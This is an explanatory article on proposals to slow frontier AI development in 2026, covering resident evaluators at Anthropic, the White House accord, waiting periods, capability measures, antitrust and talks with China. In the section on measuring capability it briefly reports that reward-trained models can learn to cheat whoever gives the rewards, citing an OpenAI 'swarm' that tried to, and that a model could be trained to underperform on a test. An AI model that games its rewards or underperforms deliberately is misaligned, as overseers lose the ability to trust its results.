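Anthropic adopted the first step of Amodei's plan without waiting for its competitors. In October 2026 it announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of its own employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The METR staff can examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, so they can tell whether it is keeping its promises.

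METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what such access can reveal. Using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research. It also said that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

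METR acknowledges that it may have overstated the change. Progress may have been faster only on tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic's earlier progress may have been better than the records suggest.

Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was doing its research, but most of the year that METR measured came before his essay, so the finding is weak evidence that he did not mean it. It is better evidence of how much there is to slow, since halving the pace would only return Anthropic to its speed of a year earlier.

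Outside evaluators can detect that a company is speeding up, but they cannot make it stop, and they need its permission to publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is a sensible reason, and METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. Still, because of the commercial race, readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

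Anthropic has also begun to slow itself down a little. Amodei (2026) described some voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. One is an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for its AI research. It is also delaying by six weeks a run of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much delay these steps would cause. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait as AI took over research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue during it. Lifland thinks this second estimate is slightly too low.

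A single lab cannot slow down much more than this for long. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI roughly caught up with Anthropic's Fable 5 in about a month. By the formula, a lab with a one-month lead that slows to three-quarters pace stays ahead for four months if its rival does not depend on it. Anthropic's customers would then leave mostly for other American labs, so the United States would lose little. But the world would gain little safety, because the other labs would build the same models.

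Amodei expects good safety practices to spread among companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but notes that candidates might name a practice just to please their new employer. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and staying there also encourages its rivals to race.

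### Rules for every American lab

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies promised outside evaluation, independent oversight by their boards, and work to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

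According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the White House published the first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. These measures remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

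The signatories did not agree to slow any development. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump's AI task force may struggle to go further because it has to reconcile Cabinet factions that *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes as fiercely divided.

Amodei now wants Congress to pass a law with five parts:

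- companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally
- government agencies, or testers that they license, examine the models
- every frontier lab takes in resident evaluators
- a lab waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors
- the government can block a model whose abilities have outgrown its safeguards.

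Earlier in 2026 Amodei had written that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough" but had seemed to be all that was possible. He wants any federal law to let US states go further, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

The waiting period acts most directly on self-improvement. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up all or most of a four-month lead, but only about half of an eight-month one.

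Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the waiting period but has doubts about blocking models case by case. Nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, so officials would have to make contested judgements. He would rather limit how much compute labs spend on AI research. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a cap on the ability of the models that labs use to automate research, and rules on how labs divide their compute, which officials would adjust as models improved. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. But labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit.

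Testing and reporting rules cost much less than any of these limits. The writer Scott Alexander has estimated that safety rules would cost about 1 to 2%. If a 2% cost came entirely out of compute, a tenfold American advantage would shrink to 9.8-fold, a setback of about five days if labs' compute doubles every six months. The estimate does not cover waiting periods or caps, which are meant to cause delay.

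President Trump's objections are easier to answer for light requirements than for rules that would slow companies substantially. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His condition about China is reasonable, and audits and incident reports easily meet it. A 90-day wait might not, if the US lead is only as long as the gap between released models suggests.

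Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter less. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those. His question about small advantages has a good answer for hacking, but a much weaker one for most other uses.

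### What to measure

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's sequel, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree to limit AI capability, measured by how far it exceeds human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

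OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure takes little computation, gives a single number and, unlike an exam, does not run out of difficult questions.

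Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected to the measure on three grounds.

He thinks perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by having it practise tasks and rewarding success. This can make the model a much better programmer without making it any better at predicting text.

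Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game the measure, for instance by training a model to do badly on the test text while keeping its other abilities.

His last objection is that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. This could make models less safe, because a model trained on rewards can learn to cheat whoever gives the rewards, as OpenAI's swarm tried to do.

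Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might prefer a different measure for commercial reasons, but these objections hold regardless. They also apply to training compute, the measure that some laws use. California's SB 53, for example, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.

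Amodei's waiting period has the same problem, because someone must decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last. The AI Futures Project suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks, along with private tests that are harder to game. Officials could also use several measures and apply the rule when any one of them passes its limit. A lab would then have to hide progress on every measure to avoid the rule.

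### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a joint promise to improve products more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. Good intentions are a weak defence; in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

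On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Their concern is legitimate, since customers paying monthly lose out if labs agree to hold back better models.

The facts known so far do not help the subscribers' case much. Executives can say that an industry should slow down without promising one another anything, although competitors can also use public statements to coordinate. OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices that summer, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up. Subscribers would find it hard to show that an agreement had made their models worse or more expensive.

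Even a weak antitrust lawsuit can discourage companies from talking to one another. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Both have a point, because labs can share accident reports at little legal risk, but an agreement to limit progress is much closer to what the law forbids. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the problem in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

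Labs can avoid antitrust problems by acting alone, as Anthropic has, or by asking Congress for a law that binds them all, since the courts generally protect joint lobbying. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the Covid pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

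Some critics think the leading labs want to freeze the race while they are ahead and burden smaller competitors with paperwork. Amodei says that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means influencing regulation to serve the company it is supposed to restrain. A freeze would also save the labs money, and Anthropic is preparing to list its shares at a possible valuation above $2 trillion.

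The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on all the American labs would cost each one little business, but it is more justified for some measures than others. Requiring every developer to get a licence before releasing a model would hurt newcomers most, while a waiting period for models much more capable than existing ones would restrict only the leading companies. Neither would restrict Chinese labs, so American labs could still lose routine work to cheap open-weight models.

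### Foreign labs and an agreement with China

Export controls on chips slow foreign labs directly, which is why Amodei supports the three chip measures in the defence bill. They can lengthen American labs' lead, which gives those labs more time to work on safety. But the controls don't make the labs use the time that way, and a longer lead might just make them more profitable.

If both countries slowed to the same pace, the lead would not shrink and there would be no limit to how much time they could gain. Amodei and his critics disagree most about this option. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead could last, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks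 failed, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits of AI are very great. The disagreement over a pause depends largely on how long the safety research would take. If it takes a year or two, American labs might finish it before losing their lead. If it takes ten years, they would need a much longer lead than any estimate in the table.

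The two governments have taken only small steps so far. Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House said it was setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but neither it nor the vague "joint guardrails" that Trump mentioned in November limit what anyone builds. Singapore has proposed a United Nations convention on AI safety.

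Beijing has its own reasons to distrust American proposals. Chinese officials call the chip controls a threat to global supply chains and dismiss the distillation charges as smears. Amodei wants an agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls", which would mean asking Chinese labs to accept limits on their pace of development while they are behind and short of chips. Chinese negotiators would probably want chips in return, and American politicians who see compute as their country's main advantage would be reluctant to sell them.

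An agreement would also need inspections. Nuclear inspectors could count missiles, but AI inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Companies guard this information closely. Anthropic would not let an American non-profit publish most of its best evidence for fear of helping competitors, and it would be far less willing to show that evidence to Chinese officials. Counting chips and measuring data centres' electricity use would reveal less but be easier to accept. The location tracking that the Chip Security Act would require could help with the count, though it would cover only American chips sent abroad, not chips made by Huawei.
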